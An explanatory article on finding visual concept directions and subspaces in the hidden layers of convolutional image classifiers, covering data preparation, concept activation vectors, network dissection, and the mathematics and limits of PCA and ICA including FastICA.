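# Finding concept directions and subspaces in the hidden layers of image classifiers: what PCA and ICA recover

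## Activations, directions and visual concepts

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "zebra" or "police van". Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The network takes in pixels and outputs a number for each category, and the layers between the two are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the network's weights until the right categories come out. Engineers don't choose what the numbers in the hidden layers stand for, so anyone who wants to know has to study the network after training.

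If a layer represents a patch of an image with 512 numbers, the patch is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A visual concept is a pattern that people can recognise across images, such as fur, a wheel or a curved edge, and it often corresponds to a direction in that space. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods for finding directions without labels. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. ICA finds directions along which the values are as statistically independent of one another as possible. The two methods can find quite different directions in the same data, and it isn't obvious that either set has much to do with how the classifier produces its output.

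### What a hidden layer holds

Most experiments on concept directions use convolutional networks. Each channel of a layer in such a network has one set of weights, which the network uses to compute a weighted sum over every small patch of the layer below. A layer with 256 channels and a grid of 13 by 13 positions therefore holds 13 × 13 × 256 numbers. The numbers for one channel across the grid form a map of where that channel responded, and the 256 numbers at one position form that position's activation vector. After the weighted sums, most of these networks apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

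Activation vectors encode different features in different layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) mapped several layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. An early layer represented textures and simple patterns, a middle layer represented features that many categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last layer before the output represented patterns close to the categories. The middle layer had separate patterns for sand and water, which both counted towards the category "sandbar", but the last layer combined them into one. A search for a "water" direction might therefore succeed in one layer and fail a few layers later.

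### Building the data matrix

Extraction methods work on a table, A, with one activation vector per row and one channel per column. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes an example from AlphaZero, a game-playing network that is also convolutional. Each block outputs 256 channels for each of the 64 squares of a chessboard, so 10,000 board states give a table of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. The table is built the same way for photographs, but this leaves open several choices that affect what a method can find.

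An analyst can keep the activations from every position, as in the chess example, sample them, or average them over the grid to get one row per image. The activation atlases sample one random position from each of a million images, avoiding the edges, where boundary effects distort the numbers. Averaging discards location, but a direction found in averaged data can still yield a heatmap for every picture, because the dot product of a vector v with the averaged activation equals the average of v's dot products at the separate positions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues use this fact in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. Averaging also changes the statistics, since a pattern that fills two of 49 positions contributes only 2/49 of its strength to the average. Averages of many numbers tend towards a bell curve, which is a problem for ICA because it needs scores that are not bell-shaped.

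One can also lay out the whole block as one long vector, but that vector is large. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 dimensions for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard classifier. This layout also makes stripes at the top left a different direction from stripes at the bottom right.

Any choice of images limits which concepts a method can find, because a pattern that never occurs in the sample cannot appear in the results. Automatic methods typically use images from a single class, as *FACE* (2025) notes. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a dog's head appears in every picture of the dog class, it adds little to the variance, and PCA may miss it. Adding images of other classes, such as buses and teapots, makes the dog's head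 a source of variance again.

Finally, the analyst can record activations before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, every entry is zero or positive, which suits methods that build activations only by adding parts together. PCA can also subtract parts, so, as Fel and colleagues observe, its approximations can contain negative values that the layer could never output. Recording activations before the ReLU avoids that mismatch but includes differences that the ReLU removes. If two vectors differ only in how far below zero some channel lies, the rest of the network receives the same input from both.

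### Scores and dictionaries

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. Each channel corresponds to a direction with a one in that channel's position and zeros elsewhere, but most directions mix many channels. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. For example, two directions span a plane. A component's score measures how strongly that component is present in one activation vector.

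With these terms, most extraction methods share one form:

A ≈ UVᵀ

If A has n rows and p channels, and the method extracts k components, then V is a p × k table whose columns are the components' vectors, and U is an n × k table of scores. Researchers call V the dictionary. Each row of A, an activation vector, is roughly a weighted sum of dictionary vectors. In an example adapted from Hänni and colleagues, the sum might combine some "dog fur", some "grassy texture" and a little "dog nose".

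Fel and colleagues show that several popular methods minimise the same squared error between A and UVᵀ but impose different constraints. PCA requires the columns of V to be perpendicular and have length one. K-means clustering allows each activation vector only one component, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in U and V. ICA can also be written in this form, but it chooses V to make the scores independent rather than to minimise the error. In *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) ran PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation side by side on networks for wearable-sensor data, and they treat the three as complementary views of one space.

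Some constraint is necessary because the product UVᵀ does not determine its factors. Take any k × k rotation R, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Then

(UR)(VR)ᵀ = URRᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

The rotated dictionary spans the same subspace as the original and reconstructs the activations equally well, but all of its directions may be different. Choosing axes within a subspace is therefore a separate decision from finding the subspace. *SCoCCA* (2026) runs PCA on image representations, keeps the leading components, and then rotates the directions and scores together to get its concepts.

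### Reading directions and writing directions

So far we have described each component with one vector, but in general it takes two. The reading direction is the vector whose dot product with a centred activation (one with the average activation subtracted) gives the component's score. The writing direction is the vector added to the activation when the score rises by one. The columns of V are writing directions.

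Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two channels of a brain recording. Channel 1 picks up a signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, say the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal s, so the reading direction for s is (1, −1). Increasing s by one changes only channel 1, so the writing direction is (1, 0). Channel 2 carries none of the signal, but its weight in the reading direction cancels the heartbeat d, whose writing direction is (1, 1). The dot product of (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, as required for changes in d to leave the score for s unchanged. Treating the reading direction as a picture of the signal would therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that channel 2 carries s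 as strongly as channel 1.

When there are as many components as channels, and W is the table of reading directions, the writing directions are the columns of the inverse of Wᵀ. For a smaller number of components Haufe and colleagues derive

V = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σₛ that of the scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, a writing direction is therefore the reading direction multiplied by Σₓ, up to scale. The two line up only when that multiplication leaves the direction unchanged. PCA is the convenient case, because principal components are exactly the directions that Σₓ merely stretches, and one vector does both jobs. ICA in general gives two different vectors for each component, and an analyst has to say which one is on display. With k-means and non-negative factorisation the step from activations to scores is not linear at all, as *Sparks of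 Explainability* (2025) notes, so those methods have writing directions but no fixed reading direction.

### Concepts from labelled examples

The best-known way of finding a concept direction uses labels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect one set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a second set of random pictures. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. The procedure returns a vector even when both sets are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard a concept if its measured influence on a class is inconsistent across runs.

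A linear classifier's weights form a reading direction, and the heartbeat problem also affects them in image networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on some photographs of melanomas, and compared the activations for the same picture with and without the concept to find the true direction of change. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on three datasets, the classifier weights separated the two groups of pictures better. But the difference between the groups' average activations lay closer to the true direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues have since adopted a vector that is also based on averages because it can be computed up to 63.6 times faster than the usual classifier.

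A more basic drawback of labels is that someone has to think of the concept first. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the list of possible concepts is endless, that each one needs hand-picked examples, and that people may choose the wrong ones to test. For the class "basketball" in the network Inception-V3, their own label-free method found that the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. An analyst who had collected only photographs of balls would have missed the jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers checked.

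### Does the choice of axes matter?

Without labels, we need another way to choose the axes, unless any axes will do, as one early view held. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that random combinations of channels in the higher layers were no harder to interpret than single channels, and suggested that meaning belongs to the space as a whole.

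Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether individual channels detect visual concepts. They used images labelled, mostly down to the pixel, for 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values and compared those places with the labelled regions. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the union of the two areas. They then counted how many different concepts had a detector in each layer.

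Bau and colleagues applied this to the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet that recognises scenes. They then multiplied the layer's activation vectors by a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space, which has one dimension per channel, and scored the new axes as though they were channels. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. It fell less under partial rotations, and the drop grew with the angle.

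The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this by retraining the top layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

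This is strong evidence that the choice of axes matters, at least for AlexNet. It is weaker evidence that channels are the right axes, because the experiment compared them with random directions, which mix nearly all 256 channels and are easy to beat, and not with axes selected by a method such as PCA or ICA. Channels also do less well in some networks. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, a now common step that rescales each channel, accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors dropped markedly. They guess that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more freely during training. More recent work, including *FastCAV*, generally starts from directions that mix channels, partly because a layer may store more concepts than it has channels (superposition).

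### Three questions about a direction

Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability and classification performance need to be measured separately. For a direction found by PCA or ICA, there are three things to establish.

- **Does it describe the statistics of the activations?** It may account for much of their variance, or have scores that are independent of the other components' scores.
- **Do people recognise it?** Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by showing 30 participants six image patches and asking which one did not belong. For their automatically found concepts the participants were right 99% of the time, against 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand.
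- **Does the classifier use it?** That takes an intervention on the network or a calculation that involves its output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) asks this about single channels, and treats a channel's contribution to accuracy as something to measure apart from its meaning.

A visual concept can appear regularly in a classifier's activations and be easy for people to recognise without the classifier relying on it much. Asphalt appears in almost every ImageNet photograph of a police van, so its texture is a regular feature of the activations for that class, and anyone can recognise it. But by Ghorbani and colleagues' measure of importance, Inception-V3 relies on the lettering on the van and hardly at all on the asphalt.

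## Principal components: directions of greatest variance

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces PCA with the example of a ball on a spring. Three cameras film the ball from arbitrary angles and each records two coordinates, so every frame gives six numbers. The ball moves along only one line, which PCA finds as the direction of greatest variance in the six-dimensional data. This works because the movement is large compared with the camera noise. PCA always assumes that large variance indicates the interesting structure, an assumption Shlens calls strong and sometimes incorrect.

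### From activations to components

The starting point is the table A, with n activation vectors as rows and p channels as columns. The first step is to centre it, by subtracting the average activation vector from every row. Call the centred table X. The second step is to compute the covariance matrix:

Σₓ = XᵀX / n

The diagonal of this p × p matrix holds the variance of each channel. Each of the other entries is the covariance of two channels, which measures how much they rise and fall together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) uses an example of 800 random points in two dimensions, which stand in for the activations of a made-up model. The two channels have variances of 0.95 and 3.43 and a covariance of −0.88.

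The third step is to find the direction of greatest variance. The scores along a unit vector v are the entries of Xv, and their variance is vᵀΣₓv. To maximise this while keeping the length of v at one, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, subtract a penalty λ(vᵀv − 1) and set the derivative to zero. The result is

Σₓv = λv

A vector that a matrix only stretches in this way is an eigenvector, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is also the variance of the scores, so the first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For Feucht's points, this component is (0.30, −0.95), with a variance of 3.71 out of a total of 4.38, or 85%. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components, until there are p of them.

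In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) follow these steps for convolutional image classifiers, using one row for each position in each image.

### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

Software often computes the singular value decomposition of the centred table, X = PDVᵀ, without forming the covariance matrix. The columns of P and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and D is a diagonal table of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of V are the principal components, and σⱼ² = nλⱼ.

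Suppose we want to approximate X by a table whose rows all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The Eckart–Young theorem, as Higham (2015) states it in *The Singular Value Decomposition*, identifies the best approximation: keep the k largest singular values and set the rest to zero. The total squared error is then

σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

No other k directions, whether found by ICA or any other method, can reconstruct the activations with a smaller squared error than the first k principal components. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that, for any set of perpendicular axes, the variance that the first k axes capture and the squared error that they leave add up to the same total, so the axes that capture the most variance also leave the least error.

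The guarantee applies only to the subspace, not to the individual directions, because rotating the k directions within it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A good reconstruction also doesn't require meaningful parts. Higham compresses a photograph of 1,067 by 1,600 pixels to 6% of its original storage by keeping 40 singular values, and the result retains all the key features. But each of the 40 pieces is a grid-like pattern, the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile, rather than an object in the picture.

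In *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, Eckart and Young (1936) asked whether the components of a table of many people's scores on many tests could be the independent abilities behind the scores. They proposed giving the same tests to two groups of people, and would accept that interpretation if both groups yielded the same components within reasonable error. The same check is easy to run on a classifier with two sets of images, and there is little reason to name a component that fails it. Passing it is weaker evidence than Eckart and Young supposed, because PCA can return the same mixture of two concepts every time.

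### Properties that matter for concepts

**Orthogonal directions.** PCA's components are always at right angles, so it cannot return the writing directions for both "fur" and "grass" if they are 50° apart. Fel and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem within a single class, because networks tend to cluster each class's activations in the last layers, and perpendicular axes may describe such a cluster badly. They think the constraint may be more useful for studying all classes at once.

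The scores of two different components are uncorrelated. Their covariance is vᵢᵀΣₓvⱼ = λⱼvᵢᵀvⱼ, which is zero because the vectors are perpendicular. Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. Shlens gives the example of a person on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the wheel's angle. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated over a full turn, but knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

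The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If v solves the eigenvector equation, so does −v, and different software may return either. The highest-scoring images therefore don't represent the concept any more than the lowest-scoring ones do, and an analyst needs to look at both ends, which may show unrelated things.

**Nested solutions.** Computing an eleventh principal component leaves the first ten unchanged. This is convenient when the number of concepts in a layer is unknown, and Hänni and colleagues note that non-negative factorisation does not guarantee it. Rotating the components to make them easier to interpret loses this advantage. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that rotated components can look quite different when the number of components rises by one.

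PCA scores are usually dense, meaning that nearly every activation has a non-zero score on every component. This is partly because PCA centres the data. If "fur" has a score of one in 10% of patches and zero elsewhere, subtracting the average changes these scores to 0.9 and −0.1, so patches without fur also have non-zero scores. The directions are usually dense too, with some weight on most channels. Jolliffe and Cadima interpreted the first two components of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth as overall size and a contrast of length with height and width. They add that such interpretation often becomes difficult with many variables, and layers commonly have hundreds of channels.

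### Nearly equal eigenvalues

If two directions have almost the same variance, small accidents of sampling decide where the axes point. Suppose two channels are truly uncorrelated, with variances λ₁ > λ₂, but happen to have a small covariance c in the sample. If the sample variances are otherwise correct, the first component will be off by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₁ − λ₂)

With c = 0.1, the error is about 2° when the gap between the eigenvalues is 3, and 32° when the gap is 0.1. The gap is large in Feucht's example, where the points came from a known distribution with eigenvalues of 3.73 and 0.67. The first component of the sample lies less than 2° from the true one.

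Two unstable components can still span a reliable plane. For example, if three uncorrelated channels have variances of 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5, and the sample adds an error of 0.1 to every covariance, the eigenvalues change only slightly, from 3.1, 3.0 and 0.5 to 3.17, 2.94 and 0.49. The first component rotates by 32°, almost entirely within the plane of the first two channels. The plane tilts by only 3°, because tilting it further would replace a direction of large variance with one of small variance.

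Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) give general bounds in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. Let E be the error in the covariance matrix and ‖E‖ the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For component j, the angle between the true and the estimated direction satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

In the example with three channels, ‖E‖ is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1, so the bound on the sine is 4. Since a sine never exceeds one, this doesn't limit the angle at all. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for subspaces, in which the only gaps that matter are those between the subspace's eigenvalues and the remaining ones. For the plane of the first two components, that gap is 2.5, so the plane can tilt by at most about 11°.

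These bounds describe the worst case, and the true error is often smaller. The classical theorem is informative only when the gap between eigenvalues is large compared with the error in the matrix. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derive bounds for smaller gaps by accounting for how the error in the matrix interacts with its eigenvectors.

Stable eigenvalues are not evidence of stable directions. Higham notes that an error E changes no singular value by more than ‖E‖, however small the gaps between singular values, and the same bound holds for the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. If components 7 to 12 have similar eigenvalues, with clear gaps on either side, it makes more sense to report them as one six-dimensional subspace than as six concepts. When Fel and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of images, the directions from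 PCA varied more than those from k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation.

More data reduce E, but the number of rows can overstate how much data there is. Neighbouring positions in one image see overlapping patches, so a thousand positions give less information than a thousand separate images would. The problem is worse when a whole block is laid out as one long vector. With 1,000 images and 100,352 dimensions, at most 999 components have any variance. Jolliffe and Cadima cite research showing that when variables far outnumber observations, the sample components may differ greatly from the true ones.

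### Concepts that are always present

Instability affects concepts that vary, but a concept that never varies, like the dog's head that appears in every picture of its class, disappears altogether. To see why, write the activation for image i as

aᵢ = sᵢw + rᵢ

where w is the writing direction of "dog's head", sᵢ is its strength and rᵢ is everything else. Centring subtracts the averages s̄ and r̄, which leaves

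xᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄)w + (rᵢ − r̄)

If every picture contains a dog's head at the same strength, sᵢ − s̄ is zero for every image and the first term vanishes. The head then contributes nothing to the covariance matrix, even though it may be the classifier's main evidence for "dog".

ICA has the same defect because it also starts by centring the activations, and it usually whitens them using the same covariance matrix. Centring removes a constant concept, and looking for independence instead of variance cannot recover it.

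In real pictures, heads differ in size and pose, so some variance usually remains. The variance also depends on the choice of rows. If each position has its own row, a head that fills 10 of 49 positions in every image is present in some rows and absent from others. If its strength is one where it is present and zero elsewhere, its variance is 0.16. Averaging over positions first would reduce that to zero. The argument therefore applies mainly to averaged activations, and to patterns that cover the whole grid, such as an even background texture.

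The missing concept is still in the average activation vector. Hänni and colleagues describe PCA as treating the average as one feature of every activation and then decomposing what remains. But the average combines the dog's head with everything else that dog pictures have in common. Some analysts skip centring and decompose the raw activations, which keeps the constant part. However, when the average is large, the first direction tends to point towards it, and the head is still mixed with the other shared features.

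### How many components to keep

Analysts often keep enough components to reach a set share of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima give 70% as a common cut-off, and call it subjective. Such a rule can discard an informative component. In their fossil teeth example, the first component, overall size, accounts for 78.8% of the variance, so a 70% cut-off would keep only that one. The second component, with 16.7%, separates a compact group of teeth, thought to belong to one species, from a broader group that probably does not.

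Variance also depends on the scale of each channel. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a channel by ten and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by ten without changing the network's outputs. This makes the channel's variance a hundred times larger, so PCA may return quite different components. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes this dependence, but it also gives a channel that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot.

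In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) made influential early use of a variance cut-off to compare network layers. They first keep the singular directions that hold 99% of each layer's variance. They then apply canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose scores correlate as strongly as possible. This analysis ignores scale, so without the cut-off it would treat low-variance directions the same as high-variance ones. Raghu and colleagues found that many of the low-variance directions were mainly noise.

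Raghu and colleagues also tested how many directions a classifier needs. They trained two convolutional networks from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the method to find the directions that the two had most in common. In a layer of 512 neurons, projecting the activations onto the top 25 of these directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512 neurons, without retraining. Keeping 25 neurons instead, chosen at random or for their large activations, gave much lower accuracy. This is good evidence that a small subspace can carry most of what such a layer contributes to classification. But they ranked the directions by agreement between the two networks and used variance only for an initial selection, so the result doesn't show that the first 25 principal components would do as well.

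## Independent components: directions with non-Gaussian scores

PCA finds the subspace that holds the most variance, but it can't reliably choose axes inside that subspace when the variances along them are similar. ICA chooses the axes using the shape of the scores' distribution as well as its spread. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the unknown distances between the microphones and the speakers. ICA can recover the voices from the recordings alone if the voices are statistically independent and their distributions are not Gaussian.

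### Sources and mixtures

The ICA model is

x = As

Here x is a centred activation vector, s is a list of source strengths, and A is the mixing matrix (earlier, A was the table of activations). For a classifier, we hope that the entries of s are the strengths of concepts such as "fur" and "grass". Each column of A would then be the writing direction of one concept. If A is square and invertible, s = A⁻¹x, so the rows of A⁻¹ are the reading directions. We observe only x and have to estimate both A and s from it.

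The model assumes that the sources are independent, which means that knowing one gives no information about the others. For two scores, the joint probability density is then the product of the separate densities:

p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁) p₂(y₂)

Uncorrelated scores can still be dependent, as in the Ferris wheel example. Hyvärinen and Oja give a simpler case, in which a pair of scores (y₁, y₂) is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The average of y₁y₂ is zero, so the scores are uncorrelated. But they aren't independent, because if y₁ is 1 then y₂ must be 0. If they were independent, the average of y₁²y₂² would equal the average of y₁² times the average of y₂², which is 1/4, but the average of y₁²y₂² is zero.

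Turning the axes by 45° gives the same four points the coordinates (±0.71, ±0.71). All four combinations of signs are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent. The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so PCA cannot single out one pair of axes, but requiring independent coordinates selects the turned pair.

### Whitening leaves only a rotation

Most ICA methods begin by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. Let V hold the principal components as columns and let Λ be the diagonal table of their eigenvalues. One way to whiten is

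z = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀx

Whitening divides each PCA score by its standard deviation to give z. Substituting x = As gives z = Qs, where Q = Λ^(−1/2)VᵀA. We can assume that every source has variance one, because the columns of A can absorb any change of scale. The covariance matrix of z is then QQᵀ. Whitening makes this matrix the identity, so Q must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

For a layer with 512 channels, A has 262,144 unknown entries. After whitening, only a rotation is left to find, and a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles. This is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as solving half of the problem.

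We can't solve the other half using variance, because the score wᵀz has variance wᵀIw = 1 for every unit vector w. The eigenvalues here are exactly equal, not just nearly equal, so more data wouldn't help. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only "up to the second order", meaning that it constrains only averages of products of two scores. Factor analysis, which is related to PCA, has the same problem. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that the data can't determine the rotation of the factors if they are Gaussian, and that non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity.

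### Why mixtures look more Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables tends, under certain conditions, towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. Scores along a direction that mixes several sources should therefore be closer to Gaussian than scores along a direction that isolates one, so ICA can rotate the axes until the scores are as far from Gaussian as possible.

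Excess kurtosis is the simplest measure of that distance. For a score y with mean zero and variance one, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E denotes the average. It is zero for a Gaussian. It is positive for scores that are usually near zero and occasionally very large, and negative for flat distributions or for two clusters of similar size. Both signs count as non-Gaussian, so ICA maximises the absolute value.

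Kurtosis makes the argument about mixtures exact. Suppose y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …, where the sources are independent with variance one and the squared weights add up to one. Then

kurt(y) = q₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + q₂⁴ kurt(s₂) + …

In an even mixture of m sources with the same excess kurtosis, every weight is 1/√m, so the mixture has 1/m of the excess kurtosis of a single source. In the example with four points, the two independent scores each have an excess kurtosis of −2, and the original scores, which are even mixtures of the two, each have an excess kurtosis of −1.

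The formula also shows that every source with non-zero kurtosis, even modest kurtosis, is a local maximum. If a small share ε of the variance of y comes from other sources, the main source's contribution falls by a fraction of about 2ε, while the other sources add only terms of order ε². A search can therefore find any such source if it starts close enough.

### Which concepts have non-Gaussian scores?

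Suppose "fur" has a strength of one in a fraction f of patches and zero elsewhere. After rescaling to variance one, its excess kurtosis is

1 / (f(1 − f)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is 5.1 if fur appears in 10% of patches, and 95 if it appears in 1%. Rare concepts are easy to tell from a Gaussian, at least when the data contain many examples of them. At 50% the excess kurtosis is −2, which is also clearly non-Gaussian.

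In between, at about 21%, the excess kurtosis is zero, even though an on–off score is far from Gaussian. A search based on kurtosis would therefore treat a texture that fills about a fifth of the patches in a dataset like a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja regard non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis as very rare, but a texture that common isn't unusual. Real concept strengths are graded rather than on–off, so the percentage will vary.

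Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers, because it depends on fourth powers. In a sample of 10,000 otherwise Gaussian scores, a single score ten standard deviations from the mean raises the estimated kurtosis by nearly one. A component with high kurtosis may therefore represent a rare concept or a handful of corrupted images, and an analyst has to look at the top-scoring patches to find out which.

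### Negentropy and the log-cosh contrast

Negentropy avoids both problems in theory. Entropy, H, measures how unpredictable a variable is, and a Gaussian has the largest entropy of all variables with the same variance. Negentropy is the shortfall:

J(y) = H(Gaussian with the same variance) − H(y)

It is never negative, and it is zero only if y is Gaussian.

Negentropy also explains why looking for non-Gaussian scores is a way of looking for independent ones. The usual measure of dependence between several scores is their mutual information, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero only if the scores are independent. Rotating whitened data doesn't change the joint entropy, and each separate entropy is a constant minus J(yⱼ). So

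mutual information = constant − (J(y₁) + J(y₂) + …)

The rotation with the largest total negentropy also makes the scores least dependent on each other. This argument is more solid than the one based on the central limit theorem, which Hyvärinen and Oja call heuristic. It also holds when no rotation makes the scores fully independent.

Unfortunately, computing negentropy requires an estimate of the whole distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja use an approximation instead:

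J(y) ≈ c (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

Here c is a positive constant, ν is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance one, and G is a function that isn't quadratic. Choosing G(y) = y⁴ gives the square of the kurtosis. A common alternative is G(y) = log cosh y, which behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| for large values. The outlier that changed the kurtosis by nearly one changes the average of log cosh y, which is 0.37 for a Gaussian, by less than 0.001.

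This makes log-cosh much more robust, but it can still miss moderately common concepts. For an on–off score, the log-cosh approximation is zero when the concept appears in about 22.5% of patches, instead of 21%, although true negentropy is never zero for such a score.

### FastICA, update by update

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997, searches for directions with the largest approximate negentropy. To find one direction in the whitened data:

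1. Choose a random unit vector w.
2. Compute the score wᵀz of every activation.
3. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w.
4. Divide w by its length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the old and new vectors point in the same direction, or in exactly opposite directions.

The function g is the derivative of G, and g′ is the derivative of g. With the log-cosh contrast, g is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. The first term in step 3 is then an average of the whitened activations, with each patch weighted by the tanh of its score, so negative scores give negative weights. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, a patch with a very large score gets little more weight than one with a fairly large score.

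The second term removes what Gaussian data would contribute to the first. For Gaussian data, the two terms are equal on average for every w, so subtracting them gives no consistent direction. Any consistent direction in the update therefore comes from the non-Gaussian part of the data.

The update is an approximate form of Newton's method. At a maximum of E[G(wᵀz)] among unit vectors,

E[z g(wᵀz)] − βw = 0

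for some number β. Newton's method needs the derivative of the left-hand side, which is E[zzᵀg′(wᵀz)] − βI. Inverting a matrix of that size at every step would be slow. But E[zzᵀ] = I after whitening, so Hyvärinen and Oja replace the first part with E[g′(wᵀz)]I, which makes the inversion a simple division. Multiplying the result by β − E[g′(wᵀz)] cancels β and leaves step 3.

FastICA can converge quickly with g(u) = u³, the kurtosis version. If the ICA model holds, one update turns the weight qⱼ of each source sⱼ into kurt(sⱼ)qⱼ³. Suppose two sources have the same kurtosis and w starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which puts it 37° from the first source. Three updates, each cubing the weights and rescaling w, bring it to 23°, 4° and then 0.02° from that source. On real activations, which fit the model only roughly, FastICA can be much slower and sometimes doesn't converge.

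Repeating the search from other starting points could return the same source again. One remedy is to find the components one at a time and, after each update, subtract from w its projections onto the directions already found. Errors in the early components then affect the later ones, which have to be perpendicular to them. The alternative is to update all the vectors together and then replace B, the matrix with the vectors as rows, with (BBᵀ)^(−1/2)B. This makes the vectors perpendicular to each other without giving any of them priority.

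### Back to activation space

The vectors w are perpendicular in the whitened space, but analysts want directions in the layer's own activation space. Undoing the whitening gives

reading direction = VΛ^(−1/2)w, writing direction = VΛ^(1/2)w

The dot product of two writing directions is wᵢᵀΛwⱼ, which is generally not zero, so these directions need not be at right angles, unlike principal components. ICA still requires their scores to be uncorrelated. If grass tends to appear wherever fur does, the true strengths of the two concepts are correlated, which violates the model.

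In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) use the same construction on language models. They run FastICA with the log-cosh contrast and keep separate tables of reading and writing directions. They use the reading directions to detect when a component is active and the writing directions to intervene on the model.

### What Comon's theorem guarantees

Comon's theorem gives the condition under which ICA has only one possible answer. Wang and Seigal (2026) state it in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. Suppose that x = As, where A is a square, invertible matrix and the sources are independent and not constant. Then the distribution of x determines A, apart from the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The result extends to fewer sources than channels, as long as no writing direction is a linear combination of the others.

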